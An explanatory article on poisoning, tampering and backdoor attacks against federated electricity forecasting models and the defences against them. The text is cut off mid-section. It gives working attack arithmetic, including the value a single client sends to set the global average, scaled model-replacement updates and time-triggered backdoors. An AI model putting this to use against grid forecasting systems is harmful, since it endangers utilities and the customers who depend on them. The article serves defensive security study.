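# Data poisoning and model tampering in federated energy forecasting, and what hash checks and consensus can do about them

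## How a federated energy forecast is trained, and where it can be tampered with

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting numbers to a server, which combines them into a shared model. Researchers at Google coined the term, and the first uses were on mobile devices. In electricity forecasting, the clients are household energy managers, buildings or substations, and the records are meter readings. In *Electrical Load Forecasting Using Edge Computing and Federated Learning*, Taïk and Cherkaoui (2022) reported what they believed was the first use of the method for household demand, a simulation on data from 200 houses in Texas.

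The forecasts cover load (how much electricity a household or district will consume), solar output, and net load (consumption minus the household's own solar generation), which some papers call prosumption. A home energy manager uses them to decide when to charge a battery or run flexible appliances, and grid operators use them to balance supply and demand. Errors in either direction cost money. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Poisoning* that an overestimate can lead an operator to start unneeded generators or draw down storage, while an underestimate can end in load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers.

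Good forecasts need fine-grained readings, which reveal a good deal about people's lives. Briggs, Fan and Andras (2022), in *Federated Learning for Short-Term Residential Load Forecasting*, plotted a week of hourly consumption for three London households. One household's consumption was low on one evening and high on all the others, which suggested that nobody was home that evening. Privacy and security concerns are among the reasons consumers most often give for refusing a smart meter.

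Federated learning addresses privacy concerns by keeping the readings with the clients. This also creates a security problem, because the server cannot check a client's model updates against readings it does not have.

### One training round

The server starts with a global model, which for this purpose is a long list of numbers, the weights. It sends the list to every client. Each client then cuts its own history into training examples. In the set-up of Briggs and colleagues, an example consists of the previous 6, 12 or 24 hourly readings with the date and hour attached, plus temperature and humidity in some runs, and the right answer is the consumption in the hour that followed. The client runs the model on its examples, measures the error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

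$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta \, \nabla L(w_i; D_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weights at client $i$, $D_i$ is its readings, $L$ is the model's error on those readings, $\nabla L$ is the slope of that error with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. After many such steps, the client sends back an update, which is either its weights or the difference between them and the weights it received.

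The server now carries out the aggregation, which means that it combines the updates into one model. The simplest rule is federated averaging. In the unweighted form that Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, use as their baseline, the new global model is the plain mean over $N$ clients:

$$w_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

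The server sends this average out, and the next round begins. Sievers and colleagues stopped after three rounds because further rounds brought no improvement, but other systems run many more.

The weighted form gives each client a factor $\alpha_i$:

$$w_{\text{global}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i w_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

In Google's original version, $\alpha_i$ is the number of examples the client trained on, so a household with three years of readings counts for more than one with three months. Sievers and colleagues also use the factor as a defence, reducing it for clients whose models perform badly on validation data. Neither formula includes a check for poisoning or tampering, and standard aggregation accepts every update it receives.

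After the last round, each client runs the finished model on its own recent readings. In many designs, the client first personalises the shared model by training it a little further on its own data. Briggs and colleagues did this and also grouped similar households together. They got forecasts about 5% better than those of households training alone, using roughly a tenth of the computation. That gain in accuracy is modest, so an attack could wipe it out without doing much damage.

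### Two measures of error

Nearly every test of an attack or a defence comes down to a change in one of two numbers. Write $y_t$ for actual consumption in hour $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of hours. The root mean square error and the mean absolute percentage error are

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2} \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\hat{y}_t - y_t}{y_t}\right|$$

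Suppose a household uses 2.0 kWh in one hour and 0.5 kWh in the next, and the forecasts are 1.8 and 0.7 kWh. Each forecast is off by 0.2 kWh, so the RMSE is 0.2 kWh. The percentage errors are 10% and 40%, so the MAPE is their mean, 25%.

RMSE squares each error, so a few large errors dominate it. MAPE is easier to compare between large and small consumers, but it divides by the actual value, so it becomes extremely large or undefined when that value is at or near zero. Solar output is zero every night, and net load is near zero when solar output roughly matches consumption, so researchers who report MAPE for either need to say which hours they left out. RMSE can also mislead, because researchers commonly rescale readings to run from 0 to 1 before training. An RMSE of 0.1 on that scale is a tenth of the full range, which may be a lot of electricity.

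### Ten clients and one weight

A real model has hundreds of weights at the very least, but averaging treats each one separately, so a single weight is enough to show what an attacker can do. Take ten clients. Nine are honest and report

0.48, 0.50, 0.49, 0.51, 0.50, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.51.

Their mean is 0.50. The tenth client may be compromised. If it reports $x$, the unweighted global value is

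$$\frac{4.50 + x}{10} = 0.45 + \frac{x}{10}$$

If the tenth client honestly reports 0.50, the average stays at 0.50. A report of 0.52, no higher than the highest honest one, moves the average only to 0.502. A report of 1.50 moves it to 0.60, which is far above every honest report. The formula doesn't limit $x$, so the tenth client can move the average to any value. Weighting reports by the number of examples gives that client even more influence if the server doesn't verify the number. If the client sends 1.50 and also claims ten times as many readings as each of the others, the average rises to about 1.03.

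In practice, honest households' updates vary more than the example suggests, because households differ a great deal in how much electricity they use and when. An extreme value may come from an honest household, such as a night-shift worker's.

### Where an attacker can get in

Three kinds of interference can cause a bad number from the tenth client. *Data poisoning* is the corruption of the readings a client trains on. The client calculates correctly from false readings, and its weight comes out at, say, 0.62. In *model poisoning*, the client deliberately crafts or changes its own update before sending it, for example by ignoring its readings and writing 1.50. *Tampering* is an unauthorised change to an update or a model by someone other than its author. For example, an honest client sends 0.50, but somebody alters the message and 1.50 reaches the averaging step.

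The server receives 1.50 and computes an average of 0.60 whether the client deliberately sent a false value or somebody altered its message. The two cases need very different remedies, though. A check that the message is the one the client sent would detect the alteration, but not a false value sent by the client itself.

The table lists the places where somebody could interfere with an update, in order from the meter onward. The last row applies only to systems that keep a ledger. A ledger is a shared record, often a blockchain, in which each entry is tied to the one before so that later changes can be detected. Validators are the computers that vote on what enters the ledger.

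| Entry point | Who could reach it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meter | The occupant, an installer, anyone who breaks into the meter's communications | Data poisoning |
| Client device | Its owner, its manufacturer or maintenance firm, an intruder who has its password | Data poisoning if they change stored readings; model poisoning if they change the weights |
| Network | Anyone who controls a router on the path or shares a badly separated mobile network | Tampering with updates on the way up or the global model on the way down |
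| Server | The operator's staff, the cloud host, an intruder | Tampering with updates before averaging, or with the average |
| Stored model | Anyone who can write to the storage, the backups or the download site | Tampering, up to replacement of the whole model |
| Ledger | Validators acting together, or a thief who has their keys | Tampering if they rewrite an entry; a poisoned update that enters in the normal way is still poisoning |

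An intruder who takes over a client device holds its secret keys and can send messages in its name. Other participants cannot tell the intruder from the client, so a change to the weights at this point counts as model poisoning even though the householder knows nothing about it. The first two rows can also describe a single device. In *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025), for example, the smart meters do the local training themselves, and a cloud server coordinates the process and averages the results.

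Attackers can also tamper with a forecast indirectly, through the temperature data that forecasting programs often fetch from an outside service. Agah and colleagues describe work in which an error of even one degree produced a large over- or underestimate of load. Putting false weather data in the training set is data poisoning, while feeding it to a trained model is evasion, which leaves the model itself intact.

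A *backdoor* is a hidden fault that makes forecasts wrong only under chosen conditions. An attacker can plant one by any of the routes in the table. Sievers and colleagues used data poisoning, disturbing a client's readings only in the four half-hours between 10:30 and 12:30. A more elaborate trigger could be a public holiday or extreme weather. This sort of fault is hard to see in daily averages. If a model's error is normally the same all day and a backdoor raises it by half in four of the 48 half-hours, the RMSE for the whole day rises by only about 5%.

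Published papers use these terms less strictly. Sievers and colleagues list a 2022 experiment by Qureshi and colleagues as data poisoning, while Agah and colleagues say its clients send poisoned weights, which is model poisoning. It helps to check what the simulated attacker changed.

### Attacks on real grid devices

Attackers do reach equipment of this kind. On 29 December 2025, they struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a large combined heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, every farm had a remote-access gateway that faced the internet and accepted logins without a second factor, and many devices behind it still had their factory passwords. At most of the farms, the attackers logged in to the substation controllers through an account named "Default"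 and uploaded firmware with 240 bytes of junk at its starting point, which made the controllers reboot endlessly. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK and the EU attributed the attack to Russia's Federal Security Service.

The controllers' firmware checks bear directly on the stored model in the table. Some of the controllers could check a digital signature, a code that shows who issued a file, before accepting new firmware. Nobody had switched this check on, and a known flaw would have let an attacker bypass it anyway.

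The network row also has a Polish example. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The attackers got in through a private APN, a closed section of a mobile operator's network that companies use to connect remote equipment. A misconfiguration allowed any device on it to communicate with any other. The attackers shut down a steam turbine, but the heat supply continued. CERT Polska asked other organisations with similar connections and found that the same configuration was common.

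Household equipment is probably even easier to attack, but the evidence is more about exposure than actual break-ins. In November 2026 SektorCERT, a Danish cybersecurity centre for critical infrastructure, published a report that identifies small private solar installations as a weak point. Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026), a Swedish trade-press article on the report, cites an official of the industry association Green Power Denmark as saying that the attackers in Poland exploited smaller plants with weak passwords and missing software updates. The Polish farms were not comparable to rooftop systems, however, because they fed the grid through their own 110-kilovolt substations. Denmark's new security rules for the energy sector cover companies that handle more than 25 megawatts, which leaves out many small installations. A professor of energy planning at Aalborg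 University told Evertiq that one hijacked installation poses no great threat to the grid, but that a coordinated attack on enough of them could cause local power cuts.

Commercial solar equipment is also easy for outsiders to find. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the security company Modat counted 7,942 solar systems across Europe on the public internet (Casey, 2026, *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*). The researchers call the figure a lower bound. Systems on the public internet are not necessarily easy to break into.

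Neither the Polish attack nor the Danish report has any known connection with federated learning. The attackers in Poland wanted to break equipment, and a broken controller sends no model updates. But if a controller were a federated learning client, someone able to replace its firmware could instead change its readings or model weights, without causing a reboot loop that would alert anyone.

### Pilots, and where the evidence on attacks comes from

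Federated energy forecasting is still mostly a research activity. *FLEDGED*, an entry in the project database of Austria's research funding agency FFG, describes a three-year project to test the method on data from solar inverters, heat pumps and customers. The project is due to end in June 2026, and its aims include forecasting flexible demand. HEDGE-IoT, a European project listed in the EU's research database CORDIS, has introduced federated learning and reports promising early pilots in local flexibility markets, energy sharing between neighbours and grid resilience, but these are still some way from a federated forecast in daily use. Salzburg Research compared federated with centrally trained solar forecasts in 2025. In Sweden, Vinnova's *The power grid of the future created with federated machine learning* describes a study, planned to run until October 2025, of what it would take to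 use the method on grid data.

*A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services* (2025) may be the closest thing to a field trial of federated learning. It connected real devices to a simulated grid and covered market participation, voltage control and network reconfiguration, but not forecasting. None of these projects is a confirmed case of a utility relying on a federated forecast in live operation.

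The measurements of attacks come from simulations. Sievers and colleagues simulated attacks using recorded half-hourly readings from 20 Australian households. Qureshi and colleagues likewise assumed that some clients were compromised and worked out the consequences. Such experiments cannot show whether anyone has attacked a working federated forecast, which remains an open question. The experimenter also chooses the attacker's share of the average. Sievers and colleagues mostly grouped their households in pairs to expose the system to a strong attack. One bad client in a pair controls half of the average, compared with a tenth in the ten-client example.

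## What poisoned readings do to a forecast

Because a client with poisoned readings still trains correctly, nothing in its update gives the server direct evidence that the readings are false.

In the notation of the textbook *Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker replaces the inputs $x$ of a training example and its right answer $y$ with

$$\tilde{x} = x + \Delta x, \qquad \tilde{y} = y + \Delta y$$

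The client then minimises its error on the false pairs, so it solves a different problem from the one the server set. The effect on the trained model depends partly on the error measure. A few extreme readings have a great deal of influence under squared error and rather less under absolute error.

One false meter reading also ends up in many training examples. If each example consists of 24 hourly readings and the one that follows, the reading for 6 p.m. is used once as the right answer and 24 times as an input.

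### From a false reading to a wrong forecast

A model with a single weight $w$ forecasts the next hour's consumption as $w$ times this hour's. If consumption halves from one hour to the next, training on accurate readings gives $w = 0.50$, as in the ten-client example. If an attacker lowers the input readings at one client by 20% but leaves the target values unchanged, an hour of 2.0 kWh followed by one of 1.0 kWh enters training as 1.6 kWh followed by 1.0 kWh. Training on that client's data then gives $w = 1.0/1.6 = 0.625$.

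That weight would be correct for a household whose inputs always read 20% low. Honest households don't have this fault, but they receive the average weight. In a group of ten, the average rises to 0.5125, so an honest household that has just used 2.0 kWh gets a forecast of 1.025 kWh, which is 2.5% too high. In a group of two, the average is 0.5625 and the forecast is 12.5% too high.

Random noise does its damage differently. If the errors in the inputs are as often positive as negative, there is no consistent fault to correct for. Under squared error, the best weight for this small model becomes approximately

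$$w_{\text{noisy}} \approx w \cdot \frac{\overline{x^2}}{\overline{x^2} + \sigma^2}$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the mean square of the true inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. When the two are equal, the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Training has made the model rely less on recent readings, which is sensible for a household with an unreliable meter and wrong for everybody else.

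### Random noise and learned perturbations

Sievers and colleagues tested both kinds of interference. For the random kind, they drew a number between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ for every time step and added it to the reading, with $\gamma$ as the intensity of the attack. For the learned kind, they searched for the most harmful perturbation $\varepsilon$ within the same bound. In general form, the attacker's problem is

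$$\max_{\varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\varepsilon),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\varepsilon| \le \gamma$$

The attacker needs some model $f$ to practise on. Sievers and colleagues trained a stand-in forecaster, a small network with two layers of 32 units, on the client's clean data and then froze it. A second network, the generator $G_\phi$, takes an input sequence and produces a perturbation for it. The size bound comes from the function tanh, which always lies between $-1$ and 1:

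$$\varepsilon = \gamma \cdot \tanh\big(G_\phi(x)\big)$$

Training adjusts the generator's weights $\phi$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big\| y - f_{\text{sur}}(x+\varepsilon) \big\|^2 + \lambda \|\varepsilon\|^2$$

where $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the stand-in. The minus sign means that a lower value of the first term is a larger forecast error. The second term penalises big perturbations, but $\lambda$ was only 0.0001, so the bound $\gamma$ probably did most of the limiting. Sievers and colleagues call the generator a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Such a network normally has a second half that tries to tell fake data from real, and they left it out. Nothing in the objective therefore favours false readings that look like a household's.

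This objective is really one for evasion, since it finds inputs that fool a finished model. A direct poisoning objective would look for training data that produce a bad model:

$$\max_{\varepsilon} \; L\big(\theta^*(\varepsilon);\, x,\, y\big), \qquad \theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, x+\varepsilon,\, y)$$

Here $\theta^*(\varepsilon)$ is the model that results from training on the perturbed data, and the attacker measures its error on clean data. This takes a lot of computation, because every trial perturbation requires training a model. The shortcut still works, probably for the same reason that 0.625 was a bad weight for honest households. A learned perturbation follows a rule, so the client's model learns to correct for it and then makes the same correction to clean inputs that don't need it. An attacker with enough computing power to train a model for every trial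 perturbation might do more harm than Sievers and colleagues measured.

The study lists its stand-in model as a limitation, since a real attacker may not have a model trained on similar data. The assumption that the attacker has one seems fairly mild for a compromised client, which holds its own readings and receives the current global model from the server in every round.

A less obvious limit is that their formulas change only the energy inputs. The values the model is trained to predict stay correct, and so do the weather and clock features, which they left alone to avoid easy detection. This describes an intruder who edits training examples on the device, whereas a meter that reported false values would also corrupt the values the model is trained to predict. Older work on centrally trained load forecasts covers more of the data an attacker could alter. Agah and colleagues describe a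 2019 study in which Liang and colleagues altered load records, temperature records, and both together. The forecasts were vulnerable in all three cases, even with attack detectors in place.

### Twenty Australian homes, ten of them attackers

The data came from Ausgrid, an electricity distributor in New South Wales, and covered July 2010 to June 2013. Sievers and colleagues paired the 20 homes at random, with one attacker in each pair. They trained two types of model on 70% of the data, using 20% for validation and 10% for testing. One was a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network with two layers of 32 units. The other was a mixture of experts, in which a gate weights the contributions of four small sub-networks to each forecast.

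The table shows how much the RMSE of the honest homes rose above its level without an attack.

| Intensity $\gamma$ | Load, noise | Load, learned | Solar, noise | Solar, learned | Net load, noise | Net load, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 20% | 10% | 41% | 7% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 26% | 26% | 93% | 22% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 46% | 41% | 131% | 27% | 27% |

Learned perturbations did more damage than noise of the same maximum size in all but one case. At the highest intensity, errors rose in 93% of honest buildings under noise and in 97% under the learned attack. Sievers and colleagues suggest that random errors partly cancel during aggregation, but each pair had only one attacker, so there was no second noisy update to cancel against. The errors more likely cancelled during the attacker's own training, over thousands of examples.

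The table is best read as a near-worst case for very small groups, because each attacker supplied half of its pair's average and attackers made up half of all the homes. Attackers would have much less influence at a utility with thousands of clients and only a handful of bad ones. When Sievers and colleagues enlarged the groups to five as a defence, the rise for solar shrank from 131% to 35%.

The readings were normalised, and errors of around 0.1 suggest a scale from 0 to 1. If so, the top intensity, a shift of up to 0.9 in either direction, covers nearly the whole range, and many of the false readings would be negative or higher than anything the household had ever used. A simple plausibility check on the device could catch those, provided the attacker didn't control the device. The lowest intensity is more worrying because such a check would be less likely to catch it, and a learned perturbation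 of that size, a third of the top intensity, still raised solar error by 41%.

The learned attack raised net-load error by 49% at an intensity of 0.6 but by only 27% at 0.9. Sievers and colleagues note that the two attacks converge at the top intensity, but they don't explain why. The attackers' own net-load error was up 59% at that point, so the perturbation was still having an effect. The drop could be chance, since the experiment had only ten honest homes and one fixed pairing. Whatever the cause, the results don't change smoothly enough with intensity to estimate the damage between the tested values.

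For load and solar, the attackers harmed their own forecasts about as much as their victims'. Under the strongest learned attack, the attackers' errors rose 48% for load and 128% for solar. This matters little to a saboteur, who could keep a private copy of a clean model.

The mixture of experts lost less accuracy than the plain network. Under the strongest learned attack, its load error rose 38%, compared with 62% for the plain network, and its solar error rose 109%, compared with 152%. Sievers and colleagues think the gate may limit the effect of local corruption. Choosing this model is not adequate protection, though, because its solar error still more than doubled.

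### Why solar forecasts suffer more

The strongest noise raised the RMSE by 41% for solar and 20% for load. Most of that difference arises because the solar error was smaller to begin with. Without an attack, the RMSE was about 0.067 for solar and 0.115 for load, and the noise added similar amounts to each, 0.028 for solar and 0.023 for load.

With the learned attack, however, the difference in susceptibility is real. It added 0.089 for solar and 0.053 for load. Sievers and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though they didn't test it separately. Solar output follows much the same predictable curve from home to home, so a distortion learned on one home's data carries over to others. Household demand is more erratic and differs more between homes, which limits how far one home's distortion can spread.

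### A fault that appears between 10:30 and 12:30

For the backdoor test, Sievers and colleagues multiplied the perturbation by a switch, $\tau(t)$:

$$x' = x + \gamma \cdot \varepsilon \cdot \tau(t)$$

The switch equals 1 between 10:30 and 12:30 and 0 for the rest of the day. At intensity 0.9, the honest homes' RMSE rose as follows.

| Forecast | Inside window, noise | Inside window, learned | Outside window, noise | Outside window, learned |
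|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 14% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| Solar | 18% | 48% | 17% | 25% |
| Net load | 24% | 26% | 4% | 4% |

The attacker achieved the best combination of damage and concealment with net load. The load backdoor was well hidden but weak, and its learned perturbation did less damage than plain noise. The solar backdoor did the most damage, but it also affected forecasts for the rest of the day, which Sievers and colleagues conclude makes it easier to detect.

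The solar percentages, though, overstate how much damage leaked outside the attacker's target window. The hours outside it include the night, when solar output is easy to forecast, so the clean error there was only 0.036. The learned attack added 0.009 to that error, but it added 0.056 inside the window, about six times as much.

The window probably also favoured solar. Solar output is close to its peak in late morning, whereas load was easier to forecast then, with a clean error of 0.077 against 0.101 for the rest of the day. The study tested only this window, and the three forecasts could rank differently under an attack on the evening peak.

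A time-of-day trigger is convenient for an attacker. Once the global model contains the fault, the fault activates at 10:30 every morning without the attacker having to alter any honest household's readings.

### Backdoors in centrally trained forecasters

Most research on forecasting backdoors assumes that one organisation holds all the data. It also mostly uses a different trigger, a short pattern that the attacker must insert into the live readings. The first such attack, BackTime (Lin et al., 2024), targets models that forecast many series, or channels, at once, such as the consumption of several hundred customers. At selected moments in the training data, the attacker overwrites a few readings with the trigger and the readings just after them with a target pattern. The trained model then forecasts that pattern whenever the trigger appears in its input.

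BackTime's target pattern has to follow the trigger immediately and appear in the same position in every channel. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes those restrictions with an attack called TDBA. Its trigger encodes where the target pattern should appear, so the false values can come later in the forecast and at different times in different channels. One use the paper mentions is misleading a forecast of peak electricity load some time after the trigger. The attacker needs full access to the training set but no knowledge of the model.

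*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack on long forecasts. Earlier attacks reached at most 12 steps ahead, while this one reached 720, or 15 days of half-hourly values. It still worked with 1% of the training data poisoned, and it changed the error on clean inputs by less than 1% on average. In the paper's scenario, the victim hands its data to an outside training platform that the attacker controls. The attacker later triggers the backdoor by tampering with a few smart meters or faking their readings in transit. This goes beyond data poisoning because the platform also changes the training procedure. A compromised federated client can tamper in similar ways, but it controls only its own contribution to the averaged model.

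BackTime and TDBA usually poison 30% of the channels, and that share greatly affects what their results mean for federated forecasting. In a central data set of 321 electricity customers, anyone who can edit the file can poison that many channels. If each customer were a separate federated client, the attacker would have to compromise about 96 of them.

### Defences that need the training data

Defences against backdoors come mostly from image classification and work poorly in forecasting. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 of them to forecasting in *TIMEGUARD* and found two main reasons they fail. First, when an attacker poisons only some channels, the clean channels hide the evidence from filters that judge a whole time window at once. Second, some defences look for examples on which the model's error is suspiciously low early in training, but in forecasting the errors on poisoned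 and clean examples become similar within a few passes over the training data.

Checks on live inputs did little better than guessing. The best scored 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and such checks made forecasting roughly 4 to 100 times slower. Repairing a finished model with further training gave partial protection but required readings known to be clean. Ten of the 13 defences needed such extra clean data.

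TimeGuard, a defence proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, uses two tests to decide which stretches of training data to trust in each channel. The first test uses a model trained to reconstruct past readings from future ones. An attacker plants a link from trigger to target, but not from target back to trigger, so the model tends to reconstruct poisoned stretches poorly. The second test looks for stretches that resemble one another unusually closely, as poisoned ones do. Training starts with data that pass both tests and gradually adds more, up to half of the total.

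On traffic data poisoned with BackTime, TimeGuard increased the average distance between the triggered forecasts and the attacker's target from 14.2 to 39.3, while the error on clean inputs rose by only 2.5%. The results were weaker on ETTm1, a set of electricity-transformer readings, where the distance rose from 0.81 to 1.44, about as much as with the best older defence, and the clean error rose by 14%.

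Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, look for poisoning in the values the model is trained to predict. An attacker can disguise the trigger in many ways, but the false target values have to pull the forecast consistently in some direction, or the model learns nothing from them. Their program, SafeTime, looks for unusual stretches that recur more strongly than readings at the same time on other days. It then replaces all the targets in a suspicious channel with estimates from the unsuspicious channels. This is feasible for electricity because customers' habits overlap. In the 321-customer data set, the other channels together explained about 93% of the variation in a typical customer's consumption.

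On that data set, BackTime brought 85% of triggered forecasts closer to the attacker's target than to the truth. SafeTime cut this to 2% and TimeGuard to 18%. SafeTime also lowered the error on clean inputs by 30%, because the poison had been making ordinary forecasts worse too. TimeGuard raised that error by 9%. TDBA barely worked on the electricity data. Its success rate was 36% with the trigger and 31% without it, so there is not yet good evidence of a threat to peak-load forecasts.

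Obioma and colleagues also let an attacker run SafeTime in advance and adjust the poison to escape it. On the electricity data, the attacker succeeded only by giving up 95 of the 96 poisoned channels, though the backdoor in the remaining channel stayed almost intact. In a central system, an attacker gains little from manipulating one household's forecast, but would gain more if the channel were a large factory.

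A federated server has very little of the material these defences need, which makes poisoning harder to detect, as *A Novel Pearson Correlation-Based Merging Algorithm for Robust Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) points out. The table shows where that material would be.

| Defence | What it needs | Who has it in a federated system |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training examples | The examples, usually with the model's internal response to each | Each client, for its own data |
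| Watching errors during training | The error on every example | Each client, for its own data |
| Further training of a finished model | The model and some clean readings | Honest clients; the server only if it has trusted readings of its own |
| Checking live inputs | The readings that go into each forecast | Each client |
| TimeGuard | The training series and control over training | Each client, for its own data |
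| SafeTime | The training series of many channels together | Usually nobody; a client that holds many meters could run it |

Moving a defence to the clients helps in some cases. If the household is honest and somebody has tampered with its meter, a program on the energy manager could screen the readings before training, but an intruder who controls the energy manager can switch the program off. TimeGuard might work for a single household, although it was designed for many channels. A substation that collects hundreds of meters would suit SafeTime better.

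Further training is the exception, because honest clients already have the clean readings a central defender has to find. Of the defences Xiang and colleagues tried against BadTime, only further training on half of the training data removed the backdoor almost entirely. Less thorough repairs can leave much of a backdoor in place. When Obioma and colleagues retrained just the last layer of poisoned models on clean data, BackTime's average success rate over five data sets fell from 80% to 55%.

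SafeTime might miss the time-of-day backdoor even when all the data are available. It compares a suspicious stretch with the same hours on other days, to avoid flagging a household's routine as an attack. In Sievers and colleagues' study, the attackers altered the same two hours every day, so SafeTime would probably treat the altered data as routine.

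## What an altered update or a replaced model does

Poisoned readings can change a client's weights only as much as training on those readings allows. A client that writes its update directly can send any values it chooses, and an outsider who intercepts the update on its way to the server can do the same.

### Crafted updates and outside tampering

When an authorised client sends a crafted update, it signs the message with its own key and the message arrives unchanged, so everything but the content is genuine. An outsider who alters a message doesn't have that key.

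Researchers often treat these cases as one. The survey *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) deliberately does not distinguish malicious clients from an external attacker who controls some clients. This is reasonable, because such an attacker holds the clients' keys. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also counts attackers at the server and in the communication channel as poisoners, a wider grouping that is less helpful for choosing a defence.

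The table shows which defence addresses which kind of interference. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Screening means judging updates by their content. Consensus lets several computers agree on one record even if some of them fail or send false information.

| Interference | Do the signatures still check out? | Defence that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
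| An authorised client sends a crafted update | Yes | Screening |
| An outsider alters an update in transit | No | Hashes and signatures |
| An outsider replaces the global model in transit or in storage | No | Hashes and signatures |
| An outsider resends an old update | Yes | Replay protection, such as a signed round number |
| One attacker joins under many identities | Yes | Identity checks at enrolment; screening may help if the updates look alike |
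| A compromised server falsifies the average | Yes | Consensus among computers that repeat the calculation, or a cryptographic proof of it |

The table omits secure aggregation, which reveals the sum of the updates but no single update, because it protects privacy and stops none of these attacks by itself. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) points out that secure aggregation also makes crafted updates harder to catch, since nobody can inspect them one by one.

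### How one client can set the average

In the ten-client example, the nine honest clients' weights add up to 4.50. If the tenth client sends 5.50, the total is 10.00 and the mean rises from 0.50 to 1.00. If the model forecasts the next hour's consumption by multiplying this hour's consumption by the weight, every forecast doubles.

The attacker can calculate the value to send. Let $N$ be the number of clients, $h$ the mean of the honest ones and $T$ the attacker's target. Then

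$$\frac{(N-1)h + x}{N} = T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = h + N(T-h)$$

With ten clients, this gives $0.50 + 10 \times 0.50 = 5.50$. Averaging divides the attacker's deviation by ten, so the attacker multiplies it by ten beforehand.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server multiplies each update by a fixed, non-zero factor and adds up the results, a single client can make the total any list of numbers it likes. A Byzantine participant is one that may behave arbitrarily, including by lying and colluding. Choosing different factors doesn't help unless the server gives the attacker a factor of zero, which would require knowing who the attacker is.

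The proof assumes that the attacker knows every other client's update, but a rough estimate is enough. The attacker can base it on the current global model, which every client receives at the start of a round, because the honest clients' changes largely cancel out late in training. If the attacker takes $h$ to be 0.50 when it is 0.52, the mean is 1.018 instead of 1.00.

The attack works in a federation of any size, but the value the attacker has to send grows with the number of clients.

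| Clients | Value that moves the mean from 0.50 to 1.00 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 5.50 |
| 100 | 50.50 |
| 1,000 | 500.50 |

Even among ten clients, an update of 5.50 is about 400 standard deviations above the honest mean, so a cap on the size of updates would stop it. The attacker can make the update less conspicuous by overstating its data count. If the tenth client claims ten times as many readings as each of the others, it has 10/19 of the weight in the average and needs to send only 1.45 for the same effect.

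### Model replacement by an authorised client

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the scaled attack *model replacement* because a model the attacker trained privately replaces the global one. This happens when the server averages the updates, which it does correctly. Nobody overwrites the stored model, although the name may suggest that an outsider does.

The experiments tested the attack on image classification with 100 participants and on word prediction with about 83,000. The attacker trained a model with a backdoor, multiplied the difference between that model and the global model by 100, and sent the result as its update. One such update made the backdoor work almost every time and left accuracy on the main task unchanged. The backdoor faded gradually as honest participants went on training. Poisoned data alone could not plant the backdoor in one round. With repeated attacks on the image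 task, an attacker who controlled 1% of participants did as well as a data poisoner who controlled 20%.

Those percentages come from images and text and may not hold for load forecasts, although the arithmetic does. It is less clear that an energy forecasting server would accept such an update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that federated learning is meant to include unusual participants, so a server has to tolerate updates that differ a lot from the rest. Households differ, but not by a factor of 100, so a server that can see individual updates has no good reason to accept one that large. Their argument is stronger for moderate scaling, which still gave good backdoor accuracy, and for updates that an attacker has designed to pass a known filter.

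### Small pushes, several attackers and many rounds

In the ten-client example, one report of 0.52, the top of the honest range, moved the mean only to 0.502. If $k$ of the $N$ clients each send a value $d$ too high, the mean shifts by $kd/N$. Three clients at 0.52 raise it to 0.506, and five raise it to 0.51. If every attacker stays within the honest range, the mean cannot exceed 0.52 in one round, however many attackers there are.

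Colluding clients can divide a large shift among themselves. To reach 1.00, two colluders among the ten clients would each have to send 3.00, whereas five would each have to send 1.50. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had their attackers split the update this way when the server selected several of them for the same round.

Whether small pushes add up over many rounds depends on how strongly honest training pulls the model back. Suppose local training removes a fraction $p$ of the global weight's error in each round, and each attacker sends a value $d$ above whatever the honest clients currently report. If $e_t$ is the error after round $t$, then

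$$e_{t+1} = (1-p)\,e_t + \frac{kd}{N}, \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad \frac{kd}{Np}$$

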